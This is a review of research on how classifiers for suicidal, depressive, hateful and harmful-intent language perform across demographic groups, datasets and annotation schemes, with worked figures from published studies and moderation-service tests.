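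Making the groups equal in size narrowed the gap between the best and worst scores from 0.46 to 0.34, but mostly by lowering the best scores. Men of colour gained 0.03, while the other groups lost between 0.09 and 0.15, probably because there was much less training data. Matching the data to US rates gave a better trade-off, since men of colour gained 0.09 and the other groups lost at most 0.09.

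Classifiers trained on the same number of users from each group still made more errors for people of colour, so a shortage of examples cannot fully explain the difference.

### The trouble with guessing race from text

The model that estimated race was right for about 82% of people in its own test data. To reduce errors, Aguirre and colleagues kept only users for whom its confidence was above 95%. But this favours people whose writing is typical of their group in the model's training data. A Black user who writes like most of the White users in that data may be dropped or counted as White. The race estimate and the depression prediction also come from the same tweets, so one writing habit can affect both.

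As alternatives, the researchers used separate tweets for the two predictions and, for 622 users, estimated race and gender from names. The gaps shrank, though scores were still generally lower for people of colour. The estimated make-up of the smaller dataset changed more. Based on names, it had too many Black users and men and too few White users and women, nearly the reverse of the estimate from tweets. Only the shortage of Hispanic and Latino users appeared with every method.

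Aguirre and Dredze (2021), in *Qualitative Analysis of Depression Models by Demographics*, looked for topics associated with the classifier's errors. In the larger dataset, users labelled as depressed talked more about the band One Direction. Misclassified users produced only 9% of this talk among White women, but 95% among men of colour. The classifier had apparently learned a link between fandom and depression that held for White women, the largest group, but not for men of colour, the smallest.

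Another topic contained words typical of African American English. Among women of colour in the smaller dataset, misclassified people accounted for 58% of the topic's use, compared with 25% among White women. Aguirre and Dredze suggest that the training data contained too few examples of the dialect and that the model was oversensitive to it. But the figure for men of colour was only 10%, so the dialect did not always lead to errors.

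### Signs of depression among Black and White Americans

For *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*, Rai, Stade and colleagues (2024) recruited 868 American adults, half Black and half White, matched on age and gender. Participants stated their race, so the researchers did not have to guess it. They also completed the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire and shared their Facebook posts.

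In one study, White participants with more severe depression used "I", "me" and "my" more often, but Black participants' use of these words did not vary with depression. Across the whole sample, 23 topics of negative emotion were related to depression. Five of them, including worthlessness, self-criticism and not belonging, were related to it only among White participants. Annotators look for similar themes in indirect suicidal language, so a classifier that relies on them might miss more Black users at risk. This is an inference, because the study measured depression, not suicidal ideation.

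The researchers then trained models on similar amounts of text from each group. The table gives the correlation between predicted and reported depression.

| Training text | Tested on White participants | Tested on Black participants |
|---|---|---|
| White participants | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Black participants | 0.20 | 0.13 |

A correlation of 0.39 accounts for about 15% of the variation in depression scores, and one of 0.13 for less than 2%. With about 434 people in each group, the difference between these two correlations is too large to explain by chance. The smaller difference between 0.20 and 0.13 could be due to chance, so there is little evidence that the model trained on Black participants worked better for White ones.

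Training on Black participants' posts did not improve predictions for them, which counts against the idea that models only need more varied data. Rai and colleagues suggest that depression may not appear in Black participants' language, or may appear in features they did not measure, such as tone of voice. People may also differ in what they are willing to post on Facebook or admit on a questionnaire. The study can't show which of these explanations is correct.

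The link between using the word "I" and depression may be weaker in some languages than in others. *Language, Speech, and Facial Expression Features for Artificial Intelligence–Based Detection* cites a meta-analysis suggesting that the link was equally present across ages, genders and kinds of text. But *Detecting depression of Chinese microblog users via text analysis* found that the word mattered little in its model, partly because Chinese speakers often leave out the subject of a sentence. Korean speakers do the same, and *Automated Speech Analysis for Screening and Monitoring Bipolar Depression* reports no significant link between the word and severity, although its participants all had bipolar disorder, which may have weakened the link.

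On krisenchat, a messenger counselling service for children and adolescents, female users and those who identified as diverse used "I" and "me" more than male users did, according to *Linguistic Variables and Gender Differences Within a Messenger-Based Psychosocial Chat Counseling Service*. A classifier that treated these words as a warning sign could miss more boys than girls with the same level of distress.

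### Suicidal language in other languages

Raihan, Puspo and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Mental Health*, tested seven prompted models on depression and suicidal ideation in six languages other than English. They also translated each dataset into English and back. The table shows F1 on the four suicide datasets for GPT-4o and Ministral 8B, a small open model, when prompted to reason step by step.

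| Language | GPT-4o, original | GPT-4o, translated | Ministral, original | Ministral, translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thai | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| Portuguese | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Arabic | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| Spanish | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.21 | 0.03 |

The choice of model mattered far more than the language. Replacing a large model with a small one to save money could do much more harm in some languages than an English test would suggest. But the differences between rows can't be attributed to language alone, because the datasets also differ in their posts and labels.

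Raihan and colleagues conclude that translation lowered performance more in Spanish and Arabic than in Portuguese, but their figures for these suicide datasets don't support that. GPT-4o's score fell by exactly 0.07 in every language, and Ministral's by 0.18. Separate tests would rarely produce such uniform drops, so these results need to be repeated before anyone relies on them.

A fairer comparison keeps the people and labels the same. *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* does this by testing models on Lebanese calls in Arabic and in English translation. With instructions alone, a large model built for Arabic found none of the 18 high-risk calls in the test set. After fine-tuning on 237 calls, it found 12. A general-purpose model fine-tuned on the English translations found 16. The four extra calls are weak evidence that translation helps, since the model changed along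 with the language. The study also excluded 29 calls because their translations were incomplete or badly formed, but a helpline operator would still have to handle such calls.

Less severe suicidal thoughts were harder to detect. Without fine-tuning, one model found only 5 and the other only 15 of the 39 test calls in which the caller had reported a wish to be dead or non-specific suicidal thoughts.

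### Audits of prompted models

Most audits of prompted models insert an identity into otherwise identical text and check whether the answer changes. *HALF* (Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues, 2025) did this for eight models, adding gender, ethnicity and age to two sets of mental-health texts. On its fairness scale, where 1 is best, GPT-4.1 scored 0.10 on one set and 0.65 on the other, while Claude 4 scored 0.53 and 0.63. A model that passes such an audit on one dataset may therefore fail on another.

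Earlier results are also mixed. *Somatic in the East, Psychological in the West?* (2025) summarises a study in which ten models generally performed well across gender and age, but their performance varied with religion and nationality. It also cites a study in which four models gave mostly consistent psychiatric diagnoses but often changed the treatment they recommended when the description said the patient was African American. Operators should therefore audit both the flags and the responses that follow them.

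Demographic bias may be worse when language is ambiguous. In *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on emergency calls in English and Mandarin. Differences by religious appearance, gender and race appeared when the severity of the incident was unclear, and largely disappeared when it was clear. Gender bias was stronger in Mandarin, and racial bias was stronger in English. The calls were not specifically about suicidal ideation, but indirect suicidal language is similarly ambiguous, so an audit limited to direct statements could miss bias in how classifiers handle indirect ones.

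Not every audit finds a gap between groups. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reports equivalent severity ratings across race and sex for 24 model configurations on 50 clinician-written cases. An apparent pattern in an earlier test came from a single name. The paper recommends using several names per group, reporting the smallest difference the test could detect, and auditing each deployed configuration separately.

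All these tests measure how a stated identity changes a model's output. A model could be unaffected by stated identity and still miss a hint expressed in a group's dialect or slang. Finding such errors requires text from members of the group. *Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection* (Junias, Kini and Chaspari, 2025) used transcripts of clinical interviews with 189 people. GPT-4o mini, given one labelled example, identified 74% of the depressed men and 81% of the depressed women.

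Junias and colleagues measured fairness by the difference in recall, which does not capture a larger gap in false positives. Their accuracy figures imply that the model wrongly flagged about 36% of men without depression and 23% of women without depression. Results by race are much less certain, because only three of the Hispanic participants had depression.

No published audit appears to have compared how often prompted models recognise suicidal hints in messages written by adolescents and in those written by adults. Adding "I am 15" to an adult's post would not replace this comparison, because teenagers also use different slang and jokes.

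### Suicide deaths in health records

An audit can also go wrong because the outcome is recorded unevenly. Kaiser Permanente's *Study examines racial inequity in suicide prediction models* (2021) describes research by Yates Coley and colleagues, published in *JAMA Psychiatry*, on nearly 14 million outpatient mental-health visits. They built two models that used diagnoses, prescriptions, questionnaire answers and other records to predict suicide within 90 days. The models did not use social media posts or any other writing by patients.

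For White patients, the 5% of visits with the highest predicted risk included nearly half of the visits followed by suicide, compared with about 7% for Black, American Indian and Alaska Native patients. The second figure is very imprecise because 7% would be roughly three visits. Suicide followed only 65 visits by Black patients and 21 by American Indian or Alaska Native patients, and the researchers used about half of the visits for testing.

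Comparisons between demographic groups in other health-record models can also rest on very few cases. *Evaluating model generalizability for suicide attempt risk prediction* reports a recall of zero for Black patients in some tests, but one of its test groups included only one Black patient who had attempted suicide. However, Kaiser Permanente found no racial or ethnic disparity in the model it used in Washington to predict suicide attempts, and *Machine Learning Model for Predicting Suicide Risks* reports comparable error rates and calibration for Black and White patients.

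Coley's team offered three explanations for the gap: worse access to care, which leaves less information in the records; fewer diagnoses even among people who receive care; and suicides wrongly recorded as accidents. Scientific American cites a 2021 study suggesting that coroners more often classify Black suicides as undetermined because they have less psychological information about the person.

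Such errors can make a model look better or worse than it is. Suppose 100 people in a group die by suicide, 60 with a psychiatric history and 40 without. A model flags 30 of the 60 and 4 of the 40, so its true recall is 34%. Now suppose coroners record as suicides all 60 deaths of people with a psychiatric history but only 20 of the other 40, including 2 that the model flagged. Its measured recall is then 32 of 80, or 40%. The model looks better because coroners more often misrecord the deaths it tends to miss. The two flagged people whose deaths were misrecorded count as false alarms.

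### Telling the explanations apart

A performance gap between groups could come from too few examples, biased labels, differences in how groups express distress, or unequal recording of outcomes. The Twitter data clearly had too few Hispanic and Latino users, but using equal numbers of training examples did not remove the gap. In the Facebook data, training on Black participants' own posts did not remove it either. These results give some support to the explanation that groups express distress differently, but only for depression.

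Biased labels are a plausible cause of performance differences between groups, but a less well tested one. People from communities where mental illness carries more stigma may be less willing to state a diagnosis, so a dataset that relies on stated diagnoses would wrongly label more of them as non-cases. Annotators may also misread an unfamiliar dialect, as research on hate speech labels suggests.

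Researchers could separate these explanations by recruiting several hundred people with recent suicidal ideation from each group, along with similar people without it. Participants would report their race, gender and first language, share recent messages, and have a clinical interview soon after writing them. Annotators from inside and outside each group would label the messages without seeing the interview results.

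If a classifier performs worse on one group because it was trained on too few examples, the gap should shrink as researchers add training text from that group. If annotators from the group agree with the interviews more often than outsiders do, the labels are part of the problem. If those annotators can find cases that a well-trained model misses, the model has not learned how the group expresses distress. If they miss those cases too, the messages may contain too little evidence.

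To correct death records, investigators would need to review undetermined deaths in each group using the same evidence, rather than rely on interviews. *Using Natural Language Processing to Improve Suicide Classification Requires Consideration of Race* describes a partial substitute. Researchers trained separate text classifiers by race on case narratives from 37 US states to identify probable suicides among undetermined deaths. But these classifiers learn from deaths already recorded as suicides, so they may repeat the errors in those records.

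### Remedies and their costs

The clearest measured gains come from changing how a model is trained. *Resampling to address inequities in predictive modeling of suicide deaths* (Reeves, Bhat and Goldman-Mellor, 2022) used records of 35 million emergency department visits in California to predict suicide. It compared ordinary training data with data that had equal numbers of cases and non-cases from each of four racial or ethnic groups. The table gives the results for the simplest model, logistic regression.

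| | White | Hispanic | Black | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, ordinary data | 0.76 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| Recall, balanced data | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| False alarm rate, ordinary data | 0.43 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| False alarm rate, balanced data | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.21 |

Balancing reduced the widest difference in recall between groups from 0.47 to 0.14, and training a separate model for each group reduced it to 0.16. Much of the change came from flagging fewer White patients and more patients from other groups, so setting a different threshold for each group might have had a similar effect. Reeves and colleagues envisioned a follow-up phone call for flagged patients, which would do little harm to someone who didn't need it.

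Junias and colleagues changed the loss function instead. Their original fine-tuned model identified none of the depressed Hispanic participants. When they trained it to reduce the loss for the group with the highest loss, recall for Hispanic participants rose to 0.88, but with a precision of only 0.24. Recall for White participants fell from 0.71 to 0.63.

Another version of the loss penalised differences between groups, and recall rose to at least 0.98 for all three racial or ethnic groups. However, the accuracy figures imply that the model also flagged about 85% of the people without depression.

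Telling GPT-4o mini to treat people equally and avoid stereotypes reduced the gap in recall between men and women from 7 points to 3, though neither gap was statistically significant. Putting three labelled examples in the prompt instead of this instruction left a gap of 2 points. Neither approach consistently reduced racial gaps.

Operators need to know users' demographic groups to measure these differences, but many users would reasonably object to a company storing their race alongside a suicide-risk score. Aguirre and colleagues warn that someone could use such information to target people. Estimating race from tweets without asking is hardly more private, and it adds errors that are hard to correct. Asking volunteers to state their group for an audit, and keeping their answers out of the product, would be more accurate and would give people a choice.

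Volunteers may differ from other users, but a random sample would have to be very large. At a base rate of 0.15%, finding 100 cases takes about 67,000 users, and finding 100 cases within a group that makes up 5% of users would take 20 times as many.

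## Whether the same limits appear for other indirect harmful language

Some of these limits could be specific to suicide, because many people hide suicidal thoughts and researchers can rarely check what an author felt. Hateful posts and requests for dangerous help are often indirect too, but they threaten other people rather than the author. If classifiers fail on them in the same ways, the limits probably come from indirect language and how people label it rather than from anything specific to suicide.

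### Hatred without slurs

Implicit hate speech demeans a group through irony, metaphor, code or implication. For *Latent Hatred* (2021), ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues collected tweets that prominent US hate groups had posted from 2015 to 2017 and filtered out the openly abusive ones. Three crowdworkers labelled each tweet as explicit hate, implicit hate or neither. At least two agreed on 95% of tweets, but all three agreed on only 46%. When trained research assistants later sorted the 4,909 implicit tweets by type, they rejected 756 (15%) as not hateful.

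The best classifier, a version of BERT trained on these labels, found 73% of the implicit tweets with a precision of 68%. It missed 36% of the tweets labelled as incitement but only 6% of the threats. The 6% may understate how often the model misses threats, because the team had enlarged the threat category from 57 tweets to 666, partly with tweets that a similar model had picked out.

Only 15 of 100 missed tweets contained coded symbols, so a longer list of code words would have caught few of them. Others depended on irony, idiom or an unstated link between two harmless-looking statements. The model also flagged too many tweets that merely named Jewish or Black people, which is an example of shortcut learning.

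Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) tried to remove that shortcut in *ToxiGen*. They had GPT-3 write 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups, with roughly equal numbers of hateful and harmless statements for each group. Unlike DeepSuiMind, the dataset therefore has harmless examples on the same subjects as its hateful ones. But each label records whether GPT-3 was given a hateful or a harmless prompt, and the statement it wrote did not always match. In a small check of the main method, readers judged 60 of 63 statements labeled harmless to be harmless, but only 42 of 62 labeled hateful to be hateful.

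Annotators also judged whether the writer of each statement had meant harm. Most annotators thought that people had written 90% of the statements, although none were written by a person. Readers evidently find it easy to imagine a writer's intention, which is a reason for caution about labels based on intention.

After training on ToxiGen, HateBERT, a model for abusive language, had an AUC of 0.96 on ToxiGen's own test statements. On three datasets of mostly human-written text, its AUC was between 0.47 and 0.60 before the training and between 0.66 and 0.71 after it. The synthetic text helped, but the score of 0.96 was a poor measure of how much it helped on these datasets.

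### Newer models on unfamiliar datasets

Indirect hatred is still far harder to detect than direct hatred, according to *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025), and most systems judge a post without its context. However, transfer between datasets has improved. In *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (2025), Cheremetiev, Ngo and colleagues fine-tuned NV-Embed, a model with 7 billion parameters that converts text into lists of numbers, and compared it with earlier systems, including one built on the older model RoBERTa. The table gives macro F1.

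| Test set | RoBERTa system, trained on Latent Hatred | NV-Embed, trained on Latent Hatred | NV-Embed, trained on the test set's own data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Hatred | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Social Bias Frames (social media posts) | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| DynaHate (sentences people wrote to fool a classifier) | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| ToxiGen | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

The two models perform equally well on Latent Hatred but very differently on the other datasets, so a test within one dataset would have hidden the newer model's main advantage. Training on other data lowered NV-Embed's score by only 2 points on ToxiGen, but by 10 on Social Bias Frames and nearly 18 on DynaHate. Some of that loss comes from differences in labeling, since Social Bias Frames counts offensive posts as positive cases whether or not they express hatred of a group.

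Cheremetiev and colleagues report that larger models transfer better. Size can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3-8B, a general language model with slightly more parameters than NV-Embed, scored only 0.57 on DynaHate. They also looked at NV-Embed's most confident errors and found tweets labelled harmless that seemed obviously hateful to them, so those labels may have been wrong.

### When annotators know the likely dialect

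Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found that a classifier can pick up bias from annotators who are unfamiliar with a dialect. They trained a model on a widely used set of tweets and split the test tweets by estimated dialect. Among tweets not labelled "offensive", the model wrongly flagged 46% of those in African American English and 9% of those in White-aligned English. Its overall accuracy was still higher for African American English (94% against 88%), because most of those tweets must already have been labelled "offensive". Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found the same bias in classifiers trained on five Twitter datasets, so it does not come from one team's annotators alone.

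Sap and colleagues then tested whether more information would change the labels. They showed 1,351 tweets to separate groups of crowdworkers, either alone, with the tweet's likely dialect, or with a prompt to consider the author's likely race. The table shows how often workers answered "yes" for tweets in African American English.

| Information given | Offensive to anyone | Offensive to you |
|---|---|---|
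| Tweet only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

All the differences from the first row are statistically significant except the fall from 26.9% to 23.2%. The tweets' wording stayed the same, so the original labels partly reflected the annotators' ignorance of who was speaking.

Using the "offensive" label less often does not necessarily make the labelling more accurate. Three-quarters of the workers were White, and some may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) warns that naming a dialect or race can also feed annotators' biases. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) summarises a study, *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), in which annotators who held more racist beliefs tended to see less toxicity in anti-Black language and more in African American English.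 The 2021 study also found that Perspective API, a popular toxicity detector, matches the ratings of some groups better than others.

The same experiment would be worth running on suicidal language. An annotator who knew that a post came from a 15-year-old, or from someone who jokes about death every day, might well assign it a different risk level.

### A hundred raters and one label

Most annotation projects have three to five raters per item, too few to show how opinion divides. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 Americans of varied age, gender and ethnicity rate the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. They removed 19 raters for careless work, which left 104 ratings of each conversation. Each rater answered 16 questions about the chatbot's last reply, on subjects from dangerous content to political bias,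 and any "yes" made that rater's overall rating "unsafe".

A safety expert also labelled every conversation and disagreed with the crowd's majority label in 34% of them. In 30% of conversations the expert chose "unsafe" and the crowd "safe", and in 4% it was the other way round. A classifier trained on the majority label would learn to accept many replies that the expert would not.

A majority label also doesn't show how close the vote was. Suppose 36 of the 104 raters, about 35%, find a reply unsafe, so the majority label is "safe". If a typical project drew three raters at random from this pool, their majority label would be "unsafe" about 28% of the time. If the 36 include 15 of the 23 Black raters and 21 of the other 81, the label is still "safe", although most of the Black raters disagree. A soft label would preserve the 35% but not who objected, which is why DICES records every rater's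 answers and demographic group.

Some of the disagreement is probably noise, because one careless "yes" among 16 questions can change a rating. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate sincere differences from mistakes. DICES is also a limited guide to suicidal language. A vote is a reasonable way to measure whether a reply is offensive, since that depends partly on how people receive it, but a hundred readers could all be wrong about whether an author has suicidal ideation, because that doesn't depend on readers.

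### Mass shooting records with missing fields

Models can also fail on a new source when the data are tables rather than text. *MASH-Bench* (Sharma and Sharma, 2026) combines 6,968 incidents from four databases of US mass shootings, with entries such as the type of place and the attacker's age. "Risk" here means the number of victims in an incident, so the results don't show whether models can detect a threat in advance.

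Models trained on three databases and tested on the fourth found 68% to 89% of the most severe incidents when the test database was one of three curated collections. When it was the largest database, the Gun Violence Archive, average recall was 20% and precision was 0.04%. That average recall is misleading because its standard deviation over five runs was 45 percentage points, which is what would result if one run found every severe incident and the other four found none.

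The good results are also less impressive than they look, because much of the supposedly new test data was already in the models' training data. 90% of the incidents in one curated database exactly match a record in another on year, deaths and injuries.

The archive lacks five fields that the models used, including age, place and mental-health status. When Sharma and Sharma removed those fields from the curated databases as well, recall on those databases fell to zero. Correcting the models for the archive's much lower base rate did not help, even using the true rate. Text classifiers can have the same problem. When a classifier moves from long forum posts to short messages, the evidence it needs may be missing, and neither a new threshold nor a better model can supply it.

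In one database, the models also flagged 61% of the less severe incidents in which the attacker had a mental-health label and 43% of those in which the attacker had none. Journalists may look harder for a history of illness after a deadlier attack, so the label could partly result from the severity it appears to predict.

### Harmful intent behind innocent wording

A request to a chatbot can be as ambiguous as a sentence about being a burden. For *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) had annotators read 1,275 difficult requests, write down what each user was trying to achieve, and label the request safe or harmful. Where more than one person read a request, agreement between annotators had a kappa of 0.55, and the new labels matched the source dataset's for only 72% of requests. The researchers chose requests that left a classifier unsure, so agreement on ordinary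 ones would probably be higher.

They then trained a small open model to state the user's intent before giving a label. Its average F1 on five public tests was 0.836, compared with 0.815 for GPT-5.4 given instructions and 0.809 for the best dedicated safety classifier. Rewarding the model only for correct labels had already brought it to 0.818, so training it to match the annotators' descriptions of intent added 0.018. Those descriptions were guesses, because nobody had asked the users what they wanted, so the model learned to reproduce how readers interpreted the messages.

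Most of the errors that a simpler version of the model made on one test of disguised requests were misses, but many of its errors on real chatbot conversations were false positives triggered by alarming words. About 30% of its errors persisted through every improvement the team tried.

*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) contains 115 sets of requests. Each set has a harmless, an ambiguous and a harmful version of the same task, differing only in purpose, and the ambiguous version comes in five wordings. On average across 20 models, replies to all five wordings were safe in 53% of sets and unsafe in 21%. In the remaining 25%, safety depended on the wording, although the meaning was the same.

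Failure to detect the risk explains only some of the unsafe replies. When the researchers gave the models the same requests again and asked what kind of answer would be appropriate, some, notably GPT-5.4, often chose a limited answer or a refusal. Similarly, GPT-4o mini identified nearly all of DeepSuiMind's texts as suicidal but seldom replied to them suitably. A model can also respond well without determining what the user intends. Replies that first turned the ambiguous request into a safer task were unsafe 19% of the time, compared with 58% for general answers on the original topic.

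These percentages are rough. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the replies, and its harm ratings differed from people's by 0.78 points on a 0-to-3 scale for ambiguous requests, compared with about 0.2 for the others. People also disagreed with one another most on the ambiguous requests. Because GPT-5.4 wrote the requests, "harmful intent" here means a harmful purpose visible in the text, and a person who really intended harm might not reveal it.

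### Ambivalence and deliberate disguise

People are indirect for different reasons. Someone who writes about being a burden may be ashamed, unsure what they want, or half hoping that somebody will ask. Someone who wants to hurt others may choose innocent-sounding words to avoid being questioned. ElSherief and colleagues note that extremist groups use coded language to mobilise supporters while keeping plausible deniability.

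This affects how long a measured recall stays accurate. Suppose 10% of people making harmful requests use an indirect style that a classifier always misses, and the classifier catches everyone else's requests. Its recall is 90%. If half of the others adopt that style because it works, recall falls to 45%, even though the classifier, the labels and the number of harmful requests haven't changed. People in distress have no comparable reason to adopt language that a classifier misses. Their language changes mostly for other reasons, so last year's recall is a better guide to this year's for suicidal language than for harmful requests.

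DynaHate gives some idea of the effect of adaptation, because its writers were trying to fool a classifier. Both models in the transfer comparison did worst on it after training on Latent Hatred. NV-Embed reached 0.90 after training on DynaHate's examples, so a model can learn disguises that people have already found and labelled. An operator facing deliberate disguise would have to keep collecting new disguises and use testers who try to mislead the classifier. For suicidal language, a fresh random sample of ordinary conversations would be more useful.

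A follow-up question is also less informative about plans to hurt others than about suicidal thoughts. A person who hints at suicidal thoughts may answer a gentle question honestly, though many will deny them, and asking does little harm if the person isn't suicidal. Someone hiding a plan to hurt others has a strong reason to give a reassuring answer, so the operator should put less weight on that answer.

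The contrast has exceptions. Some hateful posts come from people who see nothing hateful in them, and some people with suicidal thoughts write in code to avoid filters. Operators can make the second group larger if they respond to flags by closing accounts or calling the police, because this gives people in distress a reason to disguise what they write. The classifier's recall will then become less stable for them too.

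## Tests of moderation services, safety classifiers and chatbots

An operator who wants to protect people in distress can use a moderation service, train a safety classifier, or rely on the chatbot itself to reply well. Tests of these systems often mix three skills:

- Noticing: telling that a message may point to suicidal ideation.
- Grading: judging how severe the signs are.
- Responding: giving a reply, or taking another step, that suits the person.

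The share of suitable replies a chatbot gives to hints of suicidal thoughts does not show whether a better classifier would help its users. Suppose that 100 people hint at suicidal thoughts to each of two chatbots, and each chatbot replies suitably to 60 of them. Chatbot A detects only those 60 hints, while chatbot B detects 95 but replies badly to 35 of them. A better classifier would help chatbot A's users but do little for chatbot B's.

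### A moderation service on 516 forum posts

Moderation services score text for content that may break a platform's rules. In *Beyond the Flag*, Krishnan and colleagues tested OpenAI's service on the 516 r/SuicideWatch posts that their psychiatrist had sorted into four severity levels. The service gives separate scores for self-harm in general, intent and instructions. The researchers combined the three scores and divided the result into four levels. They also merged the levels into low severity (Indicator and Ideation) and high severity (Behaviour and Attempt). A second test used 405 single sentences written by a clinician.

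The last row of the table is a calculated baseline that puts every text at the Attempt level.

| Method | Posts: macro F1, four levels | Posts: F1, high severity | Sentences: macro F1, four levels | Sentences: F1, high severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.395 | 0.860 | 0.354 | 0.403 |
| Word frequencies, trained on the posts | 0.400 | 0.858 | Not tested | Not tested |
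| Claude Haiku 4.5, prompted | 0.562 | 0.836 | 0.671 | 0.879 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 0.509 | 0.724 | 0.609 | 0.871 |
| GPT-5.5, prompted | 0.505 | 0.789 | 0.737 | 0.932 |
| Every text at Attempt | 0.146 | 0.787 | 0.050 | 0.500 |

The moderation service had an F1 of 0.860 for high severity on the posts, and no other method scored higher, but a simple model of word frequencies came within 0.002 of it. Because 65% of the posts are high severity, a baseline that labels every post high severity scores 0.787. The set has no posts from ordinary forums, so the score doesn't measure how well the service picks out suicidal posts from ordinary ones.

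GPT-4o scored below the baseline, which implies that it put at least 40 of the 335 severe posts at the lower levels. So a model can be better than the moderation service at telling four levels apart and still underrate many of the people in most danger.

The service erred in the other direction, rating 69 of the 123 Behaviour posts and 21 of the 54 Ideation posts as Attempt. An operator who used these levels to choose a response would treat about two in five people at the Ideation level as emergencies. This matters more now that California law requires operators to measure suicidal ideation as well as flag it.

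On the clinician's sentences, the service's F1 for high severity fell to 0.40, or 0.43 with a simpler way of combining the scores. Krishnan and colleagues attribute the fall to the service overrating milder sentences, but overrating alone cannot push the score below 0.50, the figure for flagging everything. The service must have missed severe sentences too. If it found *t* of the 135 high-severity sentences and raised *f* false alarms among the other 270, then

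2*t* / (135 + *t* + *f*) = 0.403.

It also put 216 sentences at exactly the right level. Those can only come from the *t* severe sentences it found and the 270 − *f* milder ones it left alone, so *f* is at most 54 + *t*. Together, the two conditions mean that *t* is at most 63, so the service missed more than half of the severe sentences.

The cut-offs are a likely reason. The researchers chose them from the scores of the Reddit posts, and a single sentence may score lower than a long post about the same thing. New cut-offs might recover part of the loss. Prompted models don't need cut-offs, and all of them scored at least 0.84.

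The sentences come closest in the study to testing whether suicidal language is detected, because 180 of them are happy, neutral, sad or angry remarks that don't mention suicide. They are an easy test, though, and the researchers dropped the 45 sentences that would have been most useful for studying indirect language. The clinician had made those sentences deliberately ambiguous, and nobody could assign them a level.

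### Why every method struggles with passive ideation

The highest F1 for Ideation, the level that includes passive wishes, was only 0.32. Gemini 2.5 Flash achieved it with an instruction to choose the higher level when in doubt. The moderation service scored about 0.15 to 0.18.

Differences in how common the levels are could explain much of the gap between their scores. Suppose a classifier finds half of the posts at a given level and wrongly assigns 20% of all other posts to that level. Its F1 would be 0.56 for Attempt, which has 212 posts, but 0.31 for Ideation, which has only 54. A more balanced set of posts would therefore raise the score without any improvement in the classifiers.

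The definition of Ideation also causes trouble. Indicator is only for passing mentions of suicide, so a post by someone who is only very unhappy has to be labelled Ideation, as do posts by people who wish they did not exist. In the set of sentences, Ideation also includes active ideation without a plan. A classifier has to learn one category that covers three rather different states, and it can confuse that category with the level on either side.

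Krishnan and colleagues also blame the ambiguity of the text, which more posts would not remove. The psychiatrist's own labels may be least reliable for Ideation posts. Two other psychiatrists relabelled 20 random posts, and their levels never differed from the first psychiatrist's by more than one, with a weighted kappa of 0.94 to 0.96. But a random sample of 20 would include about two Ideation posts, too few to show whether clinicians agree on that level.

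### Added reasoning on long posts and short sentences

Chain-of-thought prompting tells a model to work through a problem in writing before it answers. Krishnan and colleagues tried it with Claude Haiku 4.5.

| | Posts, direct answer | Posts, with reasoning | Sentences, direct answer | Sentences, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.591 | 0.450 | 0.721 | 0.765 |
| Macro F1 | 0.562 | 0.435 | 0.671 | 0.685 |
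| Weighted kappa | 0.696 | 0.468 | 0.878 | 0.830 |
| F1, high severity | 0.836 | 0.710 | 0.879 | 0.852 |

Reasoning clearly made Haiku worse on the posts. On the sentences, Haiku got about 18 more of the 405 exactly right with reasoning, but its weighted kappa fell, so its remaining mistakes must have been larger. GPT-5.5, which reasons by default, was the best model on the sentences but only average on the posts. It differs from Haiku in many other ways, so its results are weak evidence for an effect of reasoning.

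Krishnan and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps the model interpret a short statement but leads it away from the rubric over a long story. A more specific possible explanation is that the prompt included a checklist of four questions: whether the post was about someone else, whether the ideation was passive or active, whether there was a plan, and whether there had been an attempt. The clinician wrote each short statement to fit one category, so the model can use the checklist to classify it almost mechanically. A long post may touch on all four questions, and the psychiatrist's label reflects an overall impression of how much each part matters, which the checklist does not provide.

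Giving Haiku labelled examples worked better than having it reason. With labelled posts in the prompt, its weighted kappa on 452 posts rose from 0.70 to as much as 0.77, although macro F1 barely changed. This is consistent with the model lacking information about how this psychiatrist judges posts, rather than needing more reasoning.

### One psychiatrist behind the rubric, the labels and the prompt

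Krishnan and colleagues claim in their subtitle that clinical framing, a prompt that defines each level by clinical criteria, closes the moderation gap. Their experiment can't establish this, because the moderation service and the prompted models differ in type and purpose as well as in their instructions. Testing the claim would require giving the same models a prompt that only names the levels, and Krishnan and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is missing. They did try three detailed prompts on Gemini, and macro F1 varied by only 0.02. This shows that the wording of a detailed prompt matters little, but not that the detail helps.

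The same psychiatrist wrote the rubric, all 516 labels and the prompt. He wrote the prompt before he labelled any posts, so he couldn't adjust it to fit the labels. But the prompt still gave the models his view of contested cases, such as farewells, and the moderation service didn't have that information. Under the IEEE Cup's labels for farewells, the same prompt would lower the models' scores.

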